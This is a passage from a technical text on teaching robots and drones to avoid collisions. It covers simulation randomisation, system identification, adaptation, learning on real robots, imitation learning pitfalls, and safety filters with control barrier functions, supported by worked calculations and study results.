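1. The researchers built 12 hallways in 3D modelling software and used nine for training. They randomised the furniture, the lights and the wall textures, which included wood, carpet, stone and glass. The results did not look realistic.
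2. They divided the camera image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells, each standing for a direction in which the drone could fly. A network learned to predict whether anything lay within 1 m in each direction.
3. They placed the simulated drone at a random point and tried all 1,681 directions from there. After each first move, the current policy flew on for a few steps. At each step, the drone earned min(1, (d − r)/(τ − r)), where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, r is the drone's radius and τ is a small threshold distance. A collision earned 0 and ended the run.
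4. The network learned to predict the 1,681 total scores from the image. The researchers then repeated the process with the improved policy.

In flight, the drone heads in the direction with the highest predicted score. The third step is practical only in a simulator, because nobody can return a real drone to exactly the same point 1,681 times and let it crash.

In one university building, the drone had six collisions in 164 m. In another, which had narrower hallways, glossy walls and stronger air currents, it had four in 55 m. A drone that used only the network from the second step had 13 collisions in 162 m in the first building and seven in 53 m in the second. Learning from the consequences of each direction roughly halved the collision rate, but a delivery robot with the lowest of these rates would still hit something about 37 times per kilometre.

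The flights do not show how much randomisation contributed, because every policy had trained with it. Sadeghi and Levine tested that separately, on 620 real images with measured depth. A network trained in the randomised hallways was better at identifying free space than one trained in the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings where they took the test images.

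Randomisation covers only what the designer thought to vary. On one flight the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. Some walls in training had a glass texture, but none reflected anything.

### How wide to make the range

A wider range of simulated conditions is more likely to include the real ones, but it makes learning harder. In an early project that varied 95 physical properties, including friction, mass and delay, OpenAI found that randomisation made training three times slower. If the range is very wide from the start, an untrained policy may fail in nearly all of the conditions and learn little.

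Automatic widening avoids this by starting with a narrow range and expanding it as the policy improves. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the idea to a project on robot hands. For the delivery robot, training might begin with a fixed delay of 0.2 s. Once the policy succeeds in 90% of runs, the software allows delays of up to 0.25 s, then 0.3 s, and so on. If success stalls at 0.4 s, the designer learns roughly how much delay the policy can handle.

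Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), in *ADEPT*, apply a similar idea to the shape of off-road terrain, which is hard to describe with a few numbers. Their software gives each existing terrain a weight,

w = exp( −(s − s*)²/σ² ),

where s is the policy's current success rate on that terrain, s* is the success rate at which the designers expect it to learn most, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With s* = 60% and σ = 20%, a terrain on which the policy succeeds 60% of the time has a weight of 1. One that it crosses 95% of the time has a weight of 0.05, and one that it crosses 10% of the time has 0.002. A generative model adds random noise to the terrains, blends them according to their weights and then removes the noise, which produces a new terrain of suitable difficulty. If the terrains become too similar, the software adds more noise before blending so that the results differ more from the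 originals.

The price of a wide range is excess caution. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot allow delays from 0.2 s to 0.6 s and braking from 1.5 m/s² down to 0.8 m/s². A policy that has to stop in the worst combination needs

1.5 × 0.6 + 1.5²/(2 × 0.8) = 0.9 + 1.41 = 2.31 m.

A robot with good brakes and a short delay may need only 1.05 m to stop. If it cannot detect these properties, it has to begin braking 1.26 m earlier than necessary each time, and on a busy pavement it may hardly move. Alternatively, it could keep the 1.05 m margin, but to stop within that distance in the worst combination, it would have to travel at 0.9 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s.

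An average-case policy would probably start braking at less than 2.31 m. If delay and braking strength vary independently and uniformly across their ranges, a policy that brakes at 2 m collides in about 7% of simulated runs, nearly all of them with a long delay and weak brakes. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often real robots have both problems, which the simulation does not show. An old robot with a slow computer and worn brakes may have both all the time.

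Even 2.31 m is not always enough. On wet leaves, the reference robot brakes at 0.75 m/s², just outside the range, and with a delay of 0.6 s it would need 2.4 m to stop.

In testing, a robot trained on too wide a range of simulated conditions stops for gaps it could safely use, and its simulated scores fall as the range grows. If the range is too narrow or leaves out something important, the policy does well throughout the simulated range and then fails on the real robot.

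### Measuring and correcting the simulator

*System identification* replaces a guessed range with measurements. For the delivery robot, the engineers need the delay t and the braking b. Dividing the stopping distance d by the speed v gives

d/v = t + v/(2b).

Suppose they find that the robot stops in 1.0 m from 1.0 m/s and in 1.875 m from 1.5 m/s. Then

1.0 = t + 0.5/b and 1.25 = t + 0.75/b.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.25 = 0.25/b, so b = 1.0 m/s² and t = 0.5 s. These values caused the crash in the braking example, and two test stops in an empty car park would have revealed them.

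One test stop would not have been enough. If the engineers had measured only the stop from 1.5 m/s and assumed the usual delay of 0.2 s, they would have calculated b = 0.71 m/s². The simulator would then reproduce that stop but predict 0.9 m instead of 1.0 m for the stop from 1.0 m/s. Engineers can detect such errors by testing the simulator on a movement they did not use for the fit.

Amano and Azumi tuned a simulator to match their real wheelchair. They drove the wheelchair in a straight line, a turn, a circle and an S-curve, and replayed the same commands in the simulator. An optimisation program then made 500 attempts to find the values for friction, slip, motor control and centre of mass that brought the simulated paths closest to the real ones. On a figure-eight, which the program had not used, the typical distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 85 cm to 11 cm.

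A simulator that reproduces the path well may still be wrong about braking. The typical speed error on the straight run rose slightly, from 0.060 m/s to 0.067 m/s. The researchers treat the fitted values as corrections to the simulator rather than as physical measurements. The air drag coefficient, for example, rose from 0.2 to 1.13, which at a wheelchair's speed probably compensates for some other error. Such a value may stop working when the load or the floor changes. The "real" paths were themselves estimated from wheel rotation, which does not measure sideways slipping well.

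The successful trials with the cardboard box also provide little evidence about braking, because the wheelchair was so slow. At 0.3 m/s, the reference delivery robot would stop in 9 cm, and even with the longest delay and weakest brakes in the range above, it would need only 24 cm. Driving slowly is itself a remedy, and Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it for early deployment because it reduces the effect of errors in physics, delay and sensing.

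System identification adjusts the numbers in the simulator's equations, so it cannot help much if an equation is wrong or missing. A *learned residual model* adds a correction:

next state = simulator's prediction + r(state, action),

where r is a network trained on the differences between simulated and real movements. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a model of this type that corrects the air forces on fast drones. Other versions correct the command instead of the predicted state. The weakness is that r is reliable only near the movements in its training data. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergency stops, so the correction may be worst at the moment when a collision is likely.

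A simpler correction is to measure how far the robot's movements scatter around its commands and add the same scatter to the simulation. Truong and colleagues collected 6,000 such measurements from Spot. Adding the scatter reduced the average number of times the robot came within 20 cm of an object from 3.1 to 2.8 per run, a small change given only 15 runs. In Kadian and colleagues' replica tests, a measured error model made the simulator's predictions worse.

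Engineers can also scan a real place and train the policy in the copy. Gervet and colleagues needed only a few hours to scan a home and turn it into a simulation. But flaws in such scans made objects harder to recognise and routes harder to plan than in real homes, which partly explains why the modular system did better in reality than in simulation. A missing obstacle would be a more dangerous error. If the scanner misses a pane of glass, the copy has an open doorway there, and the policy can learn to drive through it. A scan also describes only one place, so it is more useful for a robot that will work in the same warehouse for years than for one that delivers to new streets.

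### Inferring the physics from recent motion

A robot that could estimate its own delay and braking would not need the 2.31 m margin when conditions are good. *Rapid Motor Adaptation*, first developed for walking robots, trains a policy to do this in two stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the policy trains with information from the simulator that no real robot has, such as the exact friction of the ground. A network called an encoder compresses these values into a short list of numbers, z, and the policy learns to choose actions based on z and its normal observations. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate z from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, this network replaces the encoder. It updates its estimate as the robot moves, but neither it nor the policy is trained further.

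A policy with memory can learn something similar without a separate estimate. In the OpenAI project, a robot arm had to push a hockey puck whose friction it did not know. Networks that used only the current observation failed, while networks with a memory of earlier observations could adjust to how the puck had moved.

A policy can estimate how slippery the ground is from how quickly the delivery robot slows down. In the first 0.2 s of braking, the robot loses 0.3 m/s on dry pavement and 0.15 m/s on wet leaves. A policy that detects this difference can start braking 1.05 m from an obstacle on dry pavement and 1.8 m away on wet leaves.

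But the robot has to brake before it can find this out. If it has been rolling along at a steady speed, its recent motion contains almost no information about its brakes. It may detect the leaves only when it tries to stop 1.2 m from a wall, which is too late. It could test the brakes by applying them briefly from time to time. Aljalbout and colleagues describe related methods in which a robot makes exploratory movements to measure the physical values that matter most. Such tests would not help if the leaves begin just in front of the wall. When a robot has this problem, its first stop after a change of surface is longer than the ones that follow.

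The estimate can also be wrong when the cause is unfamiliar. If training varied friction but not delay, the network may estimate that the floor is slippery when the computer is actually slow. The robot would then leave more room, which happens to be the right response, but the amount would be right only by luck.

### Learning on the real robot

The policy could also keep learning after the robot enters service. This seems the most direct way to correct a simulator's errors, but it can make a good policy worse. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examines why, using more than 100 training runs on three real robots: an arm that lifted a cube, a four-legged robot that followed joystick commands, and a fast model car that had to park at a given spot.

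As and colleagues studied a type of reinforcement learning that trains two networks. The *critic* predicts the total reward that will follow an action, and the *actor*, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high predicted reward. After training in simulation, the critic's predictions fit the simulator, but some of them are too high for the real robot. The actor shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the robot into situations where the critic's predictions are even less reliable. The new errors then shift the actor further in the wrong direction, a cycle that As and colleagues call the *downward spiral*.

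For the late-braking robot, the critic might predict the maximum score for braking at 1.1 m, because that works in the simulator. An update based on this prediction would make the policy brake later than 1.2 m, even though 1.2 m is already too late on the real robot.

As and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far the critic's error can distort one update of the policy:

distortion ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e.

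Here e is the critic's error, β is the size of the actor's learning steps, and C measures how strongly the actor responds to the critic. M is the number of critic updates before the actor changes, and q is the fraction of the error that remains after each critic update. If q is 0.9, one update leaves 90% of the error, but 20 updates leave only 12%. The critic should therefore get enough updates to reduce its error before the actor changes. The formula assumes that the critic is already fairly close to the right answer and that each update brings it closer.

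For this reason, As and colleagues recommend that the actor learn less often than the critic and in smaller steps. They also recommend that the robot either keep its simulated experience and mix new experience into it, or collect a stock of real experience before any learning begins. Engineers should also restore the training software's internal state from the end of simulation instead of restarting it. Some common default settings do the opposite, and they found that these could make learning unstable. In a simulated race car with slightly altered physics, the standard method's predictions became far too optimistic as its driving deteriorated, while most of the critic's errors stayed near zero with the recommended settings. Engineers can therefore detect the spiral by checking whether predicted rewards are rising while actual rewards fall.

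This work makes learning on a real robot more stable, but it does not make that learning safe for the robot's surroundings. The experiments measured reward, not collisions, and a person reset the robot after each attempt. A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them, and it needs a sensor that registers the contact. A delivery company is unlikely to accept such collisions on a public pavement. It could instead collect its robots' experience, retrain the policy elsewhere and test the new version before release.

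### Collision counts from 2026

Few studies compare these remedies by counting real collisions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, did so with two small wheeled vehicles that had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. They tested four methods, with ten real runs per method on each of four tasks: an open floor, a field of obstacles, a gate wide enough for only one vehicle, and a maze.

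| Method | Runs | Ended in a collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised physics | 40 | 9 | 17 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 40 | 6 | 13 |
| Hybrid Internal Model, another adaptive method | 40 | 7 | 13 |
| IDEA | 40 | 0 | 4 |

IDEA's policy chooses from a few simple actions, such as "ahead 20 cm" or "turn left". A controller on each vehicle measures the movement and keeps correcting it until the action is complete, so the action has nearly the same effect in the simulator and on the real floor. IDEA uses this correction instead of randomising the physics or inferring it. The vehicles also wait for each other before each step.

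Liu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this should help. If the simulated and real positions after one action differ by at most ε on average, then

| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ γ L ε / (1 − γ),

where L is the most that the expected future reward can change per unit of distance. Unlike the simulation lemma in the previous section, this limit shrinks as the physical error shrinks. In the real runs, a 20 cm step covered 19.4 cm with IDEA and 13.4 cm with randomised physics. If that were the only error, the limit would be 11 times lower for IDEA.

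In the same measurements, the other methods' vehicles moved only about two-thirds to three-quarters as far as the policy intended, which may explain their poor results. A better controller might have removed much of the difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the value of accurate low-level control than about randomisation or adaptation in general. The difference between six and nine collisions is also too small to show that adaptation beats randomisation.

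The conditions were also favourable, because external cameras tracked the vehicles' positions and the obstacles did not move. Waiting for the other vehicle made the tasks take longer and would not be possible with a pedestrian. Even in these conditions, 40 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of several per cent.

Tan and colleagues instead limited the safety cost, enforcing the limit with the kind of adjustable penalty described earlier. With this method, the drone reached its goal in all 10,240 simulated flights among four cylinders and entered an obstacle in 0.44% of them. With a low fixed penalty, it also always reached its goal but flew through obstacles in 99% of flights. With a fixed penalty eight times as high, the collision rate fell to 0.29%, but the drone reached its goal in only 19% of flights.

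An older method with a fixed penalty had no collisions in this test and reached every goal. It kept much further from the cylinders than the new method and tracked its target speed less closely. With twice as many obstacles placed closer together, it reached the goal in 58% of flights, compared with 99% for the new method.

Without further training, the policy then flew a real drone around a circuit of 12 legs between four cylinders, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m. The drone reached all 12 goals and completed 11 legs without a collision. On the other leg, it entered a cylinder by up to 8 cm. It did not hit anything, because the cylinders existed only in the policy's map and the physical obstacles in the room were rough stand-ins for them. The policy was given the position and size of each cylinder in advance, and motion-capture cameras helped to track the drone. The test therefore measured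 how well the flying transferred from simulation to a real drone, not whether the drone could detect obstacles.

In 100 flights in a second, more detailed simulator, the worst intrusion had been 9.7 cm, while the average deepest intrusion had been only 1.9 cm. Testing a policy in a simulator it did not train in is much cheaper than a crash, and here it predicted the size of the real error quite well.

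Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's map to allow for such errors. An extra 10 cm around each cylinder would have covered the 8 cm intrusion and narrowed the tightest gap from 1.01 m to 0.81 m. The researchers measured clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so a real drone needs a further margin at least as wide as the distance from its centre to its propeller tips.

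## Learning collision avoidance from real-world examples

Recordings of a real machine contain its actual delay and braking, and the images its camera captured in low sun. A policy trained to imitate these recordings doesn't rely on anyone having modelled those effects correctly. This advantage lasts only while the policy drives a similar machine in similar condition.

Recordings provide much less information about danger, because good drivers rarely come close to crashing. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of difficult driving situations, illustrates how rare such material is. An automatic search of driving logs kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, which left 0.03%.

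Good drivers also seldom show how to recover from mistakes. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five navigation models trained by imitation. One task was to drive less than 4 m along a corridor towards a cardboard box. Two models succeeded in all three attempts, while the other three had collisions. Guerrier and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortage of collisions and recoveries in the training data and to the models' lack of explicit geometric reasoning. Their tests do not show how much each factor contributed.

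### How small mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why it matters so much when training examples don't show how to recover from mistakes. Suppose a run has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean touching an obstacle. Suppose also that in the situations the expert met, the learner picks a different action from the expert with average probability ε.

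- Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it adds no cost.
- The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε.
- After a mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε says nothing about how it acts there. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.

Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

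A policy that makes four decisions per second makes 1,000 in just over four minutes. With ε = 0.001, it would make one mistake on average if it only faced the situations the expert faces. The bound is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, which is the highest total penalty possible, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound is a worst case, but the real cost can still be high. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the learner predicts each yes-or-no answer from its previous one. An error then persists until another error cancels it, and the expected number of wrong answers is

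T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4ε) ≈ 284.

Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first copies an expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

Now ε describes the learner's own situations, so it applies throughout the run and the expected number of mistakes is Tε. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

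extra cost ≤ uTε.

If recovering from a mistake adds a penalty of at most 5, the bound for the same run is 5 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 5. Making the run ten times as long multiplies this bound by 10 and the bound for plain imitation by 100.

Both results require costs between 0 and 1, and an ε that is at least the chance of disagreeing with the expert. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant that does not grow with T. The guarantee applies to the best policy from many rounds of training, and the number of rounds grows roughly with uT. Using 0.001 for both methods favors DAgger, because its learner has to match the expert in a wider range of situations. The value of u matters most for collisions. If one wrong turn leaves the robot stuck under a fence for the rest of the run, u can be close to T, and the bound is again about T²ε.

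Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, extra laps by the expert did not help plain imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. The learner trained with DAgger got stuck too, but it then received labels for those positions and learned to get free.

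Outside a game, using DAgger requires someone to let the learner make mistakes. Developers still use it where they can. For example, *VbotNav-0* (2026), a navigation model for indoor and outdoor robots, was trained partly on DAgger data.

The T² bound also depends on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible when the action is a button press, but a learned steering angle is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. An error that grows by 1% per step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

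This too is a worst case, and for stable systems it applies to policies that respond smoothly and predictably to the current state. A policy can avoid it by committing to several actions at a time or by learning from demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. For button-like actions, the outlook is better than T² suggests. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that changing the training loss can remove the harmful effect of long runs.

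Developers can also generate the missing examples. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on SparseDrive, a learned driving planner, in simulated near-crashes. Extra recovery data lowered its collision rate from 28.0% to 23.8%, and generated dangerous scenes lowered it to 12.2%. In a similar test, *CriticalScenes* (2026) cut SparseDrive's rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but lowered another planner's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The improved SparseDrive followed recorded paths less closely than the original, so a developer who chose between them by how well they imitated would have kept the one that crashed more. Developers can also use reinforcement learning in simulation. In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) used it to raise an imitation-trained policy's simulated success rate from 52.0% to 58.7%.

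### Which rule the examples taught

A policy can reproduce its examples almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. This can happen through *causal confusion*, which means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that learned this rule does not brake for a pedestrian.

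This can happen without a dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that receive recent observations, infer the previous action from them and repeat it. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions per second and brakes once a minute for two seconds. The action changes twice in 600 decisions, so "do the same as before" is right 99.7% of the time, but a car that follows this rule never starts to brake.

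De Haan and colleagues cite driving tests in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's recorded actions better than one without it. But when the policies drove, the one that received the path averaged 6.49 collisions and the other averaged 3.38, although both counts varied widely.

The researchers propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a guess about which inputs caused the expert's actions. To choose among the subsets, the researchers either ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most from subset to subset, or let the network act using different subsets and compare the rewards. This took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger did, but the tests were on simple control tasks and video games.

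A more direct check is to change one thing in the scene and see whether the plan changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Leaderboard* with six publicly released driving policies and 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. They erased the pedestrian from the image and, in a separate edit, darkened the image to look like night. They also repeated the scenes with the car's reported speed set to 4 and 8 m/s, because the car was standing still in most of the recordings.

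In 787 of the 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian in view would have brought the car within 1 m of the pedestrian's position. With the pedestrian visible, the plan moved clearly away in only 15 of those 787 cases, or 1.9%. In further tests on a second set of recordings, erasing the pedestrian changed each policy's plans less than half as much as darkening the picture did. Collisions depended mainly on how far a policy planned to drive. One policy seldom reached the pedestrian because it planned to cover only half the distance the human driver had covered.

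These results do not give a collision rate, because the policies never drove, and one that does not respond to a pedestrian in one 2.5-second plan might respond in the next. A false speed may also disrupt a policy's planning when its images show a stationary car. A weak response does not prove causal confusion either, since one of the six policies had trained only in simulation and might have failed to recognise real pedestrians.

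*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a policy can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and route instructions. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), during near-collisions, policies that drove well in simulation often failed to predict in time how other vehicles would move. Correcting the mistaken predictions inside the network produced safer plans.

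A policy can also learn to avoid obstacles and still go to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

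Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a correct reward, so the problem is not limited to imitation. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes the danger that arises when situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute are rare in training but common in use. A delivery robot whose training routes all ended at the far end of the street could similarly learn to go there instead of to the delivery address, and a test that counted only collisions would not detect the mistake.

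Robot arms show a similar weakness. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot model reached for a bottle of salad dressing after researchers had removed it. It also carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that several models tended to ignore instructions completely. This may help explain why telling robots to be careful had so little effect in the kitchen tests described earlier.

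More varied training can make the intended goal easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But a large dataset can still lack the right kind of variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcut learning to combining robot datasets that each contain little variety and differ greatly from one another.

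### More places or more hours

*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety in training data helps robots navigate real pavements. The data came from a game in which players steer small robots over the internet. After cleaning, the researchers had 4,565 hours of recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries. They trained policies to reach a given coordinate using a camera and no map, and tested them in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. They excluded training data recorded within 95 km of the test sites.

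The test routes had 30 segments of 30 to 90 m, and each policy attempted every segment three times. In total, the robots drove 125 km by themselves over 120 hours. One experiment compared general training with local training:

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m |
|---|---|
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test location | 0.67 |
| 25 hours from the test location only | 1.86 |

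The policies trained only locally tended to ignore the goal and repeat the route from their recordings, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level. In Wuhan, where the route passed the same place several times with different goals, the policy often set off in the wrong direction. The 1.86 figure also includes results from a policy that only drove straight ahead, and the researchers could not determine why it did so.

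Suomela and colleagues then trained 21 policies on different numbers of locations and hours. More hours from the same places soon stopped helping, and the benefit seemed to level off at about two hours per location. More locations kept helping up to 64, the most in this experiment. With N locations, the failure rate followed

failure rate = β × N^(−0.229),

where β is a constant. Doubling N multiplies failures by 2^(−0.229) = 0.85, a reduction of about 15%.

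If each doubling of locations continued to multiply failures by 0.85, halving the failures would take 4.27 doublings, or about 19 times as many locations. A tenfold reduction would take 14.17 doublings, or about 18,000 times as many. Starting from 64 locations, that means about 1,200 locations to halve failures and 1.2 million to cut them tenfold. Small errors matter when extrapolating this far. With the unrounded exponent, the multiples are 21 and 23,000.

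The larger figure is too uncertain to plan a dataset around. The trend comes from at most 64 training locations and four test sites, and the locations were not equally useful. One set of eight produced policies that spun in endless circles in Kenya. As a collection grows, new places may also increasingly resemble old ones. Some failures have causes that more locations cannot remove, such as GPS errors, network delays and the policy's lack of memory. If those cause more than a tenth of today's failures, adding locations alone cannot cut failures tenfold. However, selecting recordings better might reduce failures faster than the trend predicts.

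We also cannot infer from the 15% drop in failures that collisions fell by 15%. A segment counted as failed if the robot hit something and could not free itself, strayed too far from the route to recover, or needed an operator to prevent harm. A robot that clipped a bollard and carried on could therefore still pass. The policy trained on 153 locations failed most often by leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn. *NavWAM* (2026) tested three navigation methods in 24 real runs each and counted wandering off separately from collisions and safety stops. One method wandered off 13 times and had 7 collisions or safety stops, while another wandered off 3 times and also had 7. Adding the two kinds of failure together would make the second method look twice as safe, with 10 failures instead of 20.

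A policy's design can matter as well as its data. In the same study of pavement robots, a simple policy that used only the latest image did better than one that used several recent images. The researchers suspected that the policy with several images relied too much on the similarity between successive images and reacted less to obstacles. This resembles the copycat problem, although delays in the internet connection may also have contributed.

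### Asking people which path is better

Recordings contain only the path the operator took, which may have been a poor one. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) added human judgments about alternative paths. For each of 187,920 moments in an existing set of robot recordings, they drew four possible paths on the image. One was the recorded path, two were copies rotated to the left and right, and the fourth usually went towards the side an annotator preferred. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs and chose the safer or more appropriate one, which produced over 1.1 million comparisons.

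The researchers used these choices in two ways. One was ordinary imitation, with the most preferred path in place of the recorded one. The other was to train a reward model that gives each path a score R, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

If path A scores 2 points more than path B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer path A 88% of the time. On new images, the model picked the same path as the annotators in 83% of comparisons. The navigation policy then learned to produce paths with high scores, with a penalty for paths that differed too much from those it had produced before. This limits how far the policy can shift towards strange paths that the reward model scores too highly.

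Seneviratne and colleagues tested three navigation models on a four-legged robot in three settings: an open room with an approaching pedestrian, a corridor with glass walls and pillars, and a narrow passage between desks. They ran each combination of model, training method and setting five times, for a total of 135 trials. The controller that followed the chosen path had no obstacle avoidance of its own.

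| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions or interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths | 9 of 45 (20%) | 0.96 |
| Preferred paths | 22 of 45 (49%) | 0.53 |
| Learned reward | 25 of 45 (56%) | 0.21 |

The improvement over recorded paths is large, but the difference between 22 and 25 successes could easily be due to chance. The benefit also varied between models. ViNT had slightly more collisions or interventions after training on preferred paths, at 1.0 per run instead of 0.93. OmniVLA had none in the open room when trained on recorded paths, but it also never reached its goal there.

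The annotators judged images from places that a human operator had steered the robot to. Their choices can correct a path that passes too close to a desk, but they don't show the policy what to do from positions the robot would reach only through the policy's own mistakes. An annotator who overlooks a pane of glass in the image may also prefer the path that goes through it.

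## Checking and overriding actions while the machine moves

Neither simulation nor recordings can guarantee that a policy will act safely in a new situation. Designers can therefore enforce the rule separately with a *safety filter*, which checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks the dangerous ones. The filter can use sensors that the policy lacks. Engineers can test it without understanding the policy and add it to an existing policy without retraining. But a filter usually contains little information about the task, so the robot may get stuck even though the filter keeps it safe.

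### Leaving room to stop

A typical filter repeats three steps many times per second:

1. Estimate the free space around the robot from its sensors.
2. Predict where the proposed action would take the robot and how fast it would then be moving.
3. Allow the action if the robot could still stop within the free space. Otherwise, choose a similar action that leaves a safe stop, or brake.

Suppose the delivery robot has a free distance d ahead. With the delay t = 0.2 s and braking b = 1.5 m/s² used earlier, its stopping distance vt + v²/(2b) must be no greater than d. Solving for the speed gives

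v ≤ √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt.

With 0.6 m of free space, the speed limit is √(0.09 + 1.8) − 0.3 = 1.07 m/s. At that speed the robot has to start braking immediately, and the limit falls as it gets closer to the obstacle.

Now suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 0.2 m, so the obstacle is really 0.4 m away. The robot brakes to stop after 0.6 m and reaches the obstacle with 0.2 m of braking still to go. It hits at

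√(2 × 1.5 × 0.2) = 0.77 m/s.

The filter calculated correctly, but from a false reading. Stronger brakes would make this crash worse, because the filter would approve a higher speed. With twice the braking, the robot would crash at 1.10 m/s. An error in the physical model is just as dangerous. If the distance is right but wet leaves halve the braking, the robot crashes at 0.76 m/s.

Designers can subtract the largest sensor error they expect from each distance reading. Treating a reading of 0.6 m as 0.4 m lowers the speed limit to 0.84 m/s and prevents the first crash. This does not help when the sensor misses a pane of glass altogether, because the error may then be several metres.

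### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns the safety condition into a limit on the robot's commands that tightens gradually near danger. The function, h, is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, it may not fall at all.

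To see why this works, let s be the time since the filter started. Then

d/ds (h eᵅˢ) = (ḣ + αh) eᵅˢ ≥ 0.

The quantity h eᵅˢ therefore never falls, which means that h(s) ≥ h(0) e⁻ᵅˢ. If h starts positive, it stays positive.

For a robot driving straight at a wall, a suitable h is the distance that would be left after full braking. Ignoring the delay, h = x − v²/(2b), where x is the distance to the wall. The distance shrinks at rate v, and an acceleration a changes the speed, so ḣ = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

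a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

When h = 0, the limit is −b, which is full braking. If the robot is 0.6 m from the wall at 1 m/s and α is 2 per second, h is 0.27 m and the robot must brake at 0.7 m/s² or harder. A larger α lets the robot brake later and then more sharply. To account for the delay, the filter can apply the condition to the state it predicts for the moment the brakes take effect.

When a robot can move in several directions, many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter then usually picks the one closest to the policy's output.

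### Robot arms and obstacles they never trained with

Robot arms often learn from demonstrations in uncluttered space. To test them among obstacles, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) created a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, in *VLSA*. They took 16 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, from an older benchmark called LIBERO and added an obstacle either near the target object or in the arm's path. This gave 32 scenarios with 50 runs each. A collision does not end a run, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still complete the task.

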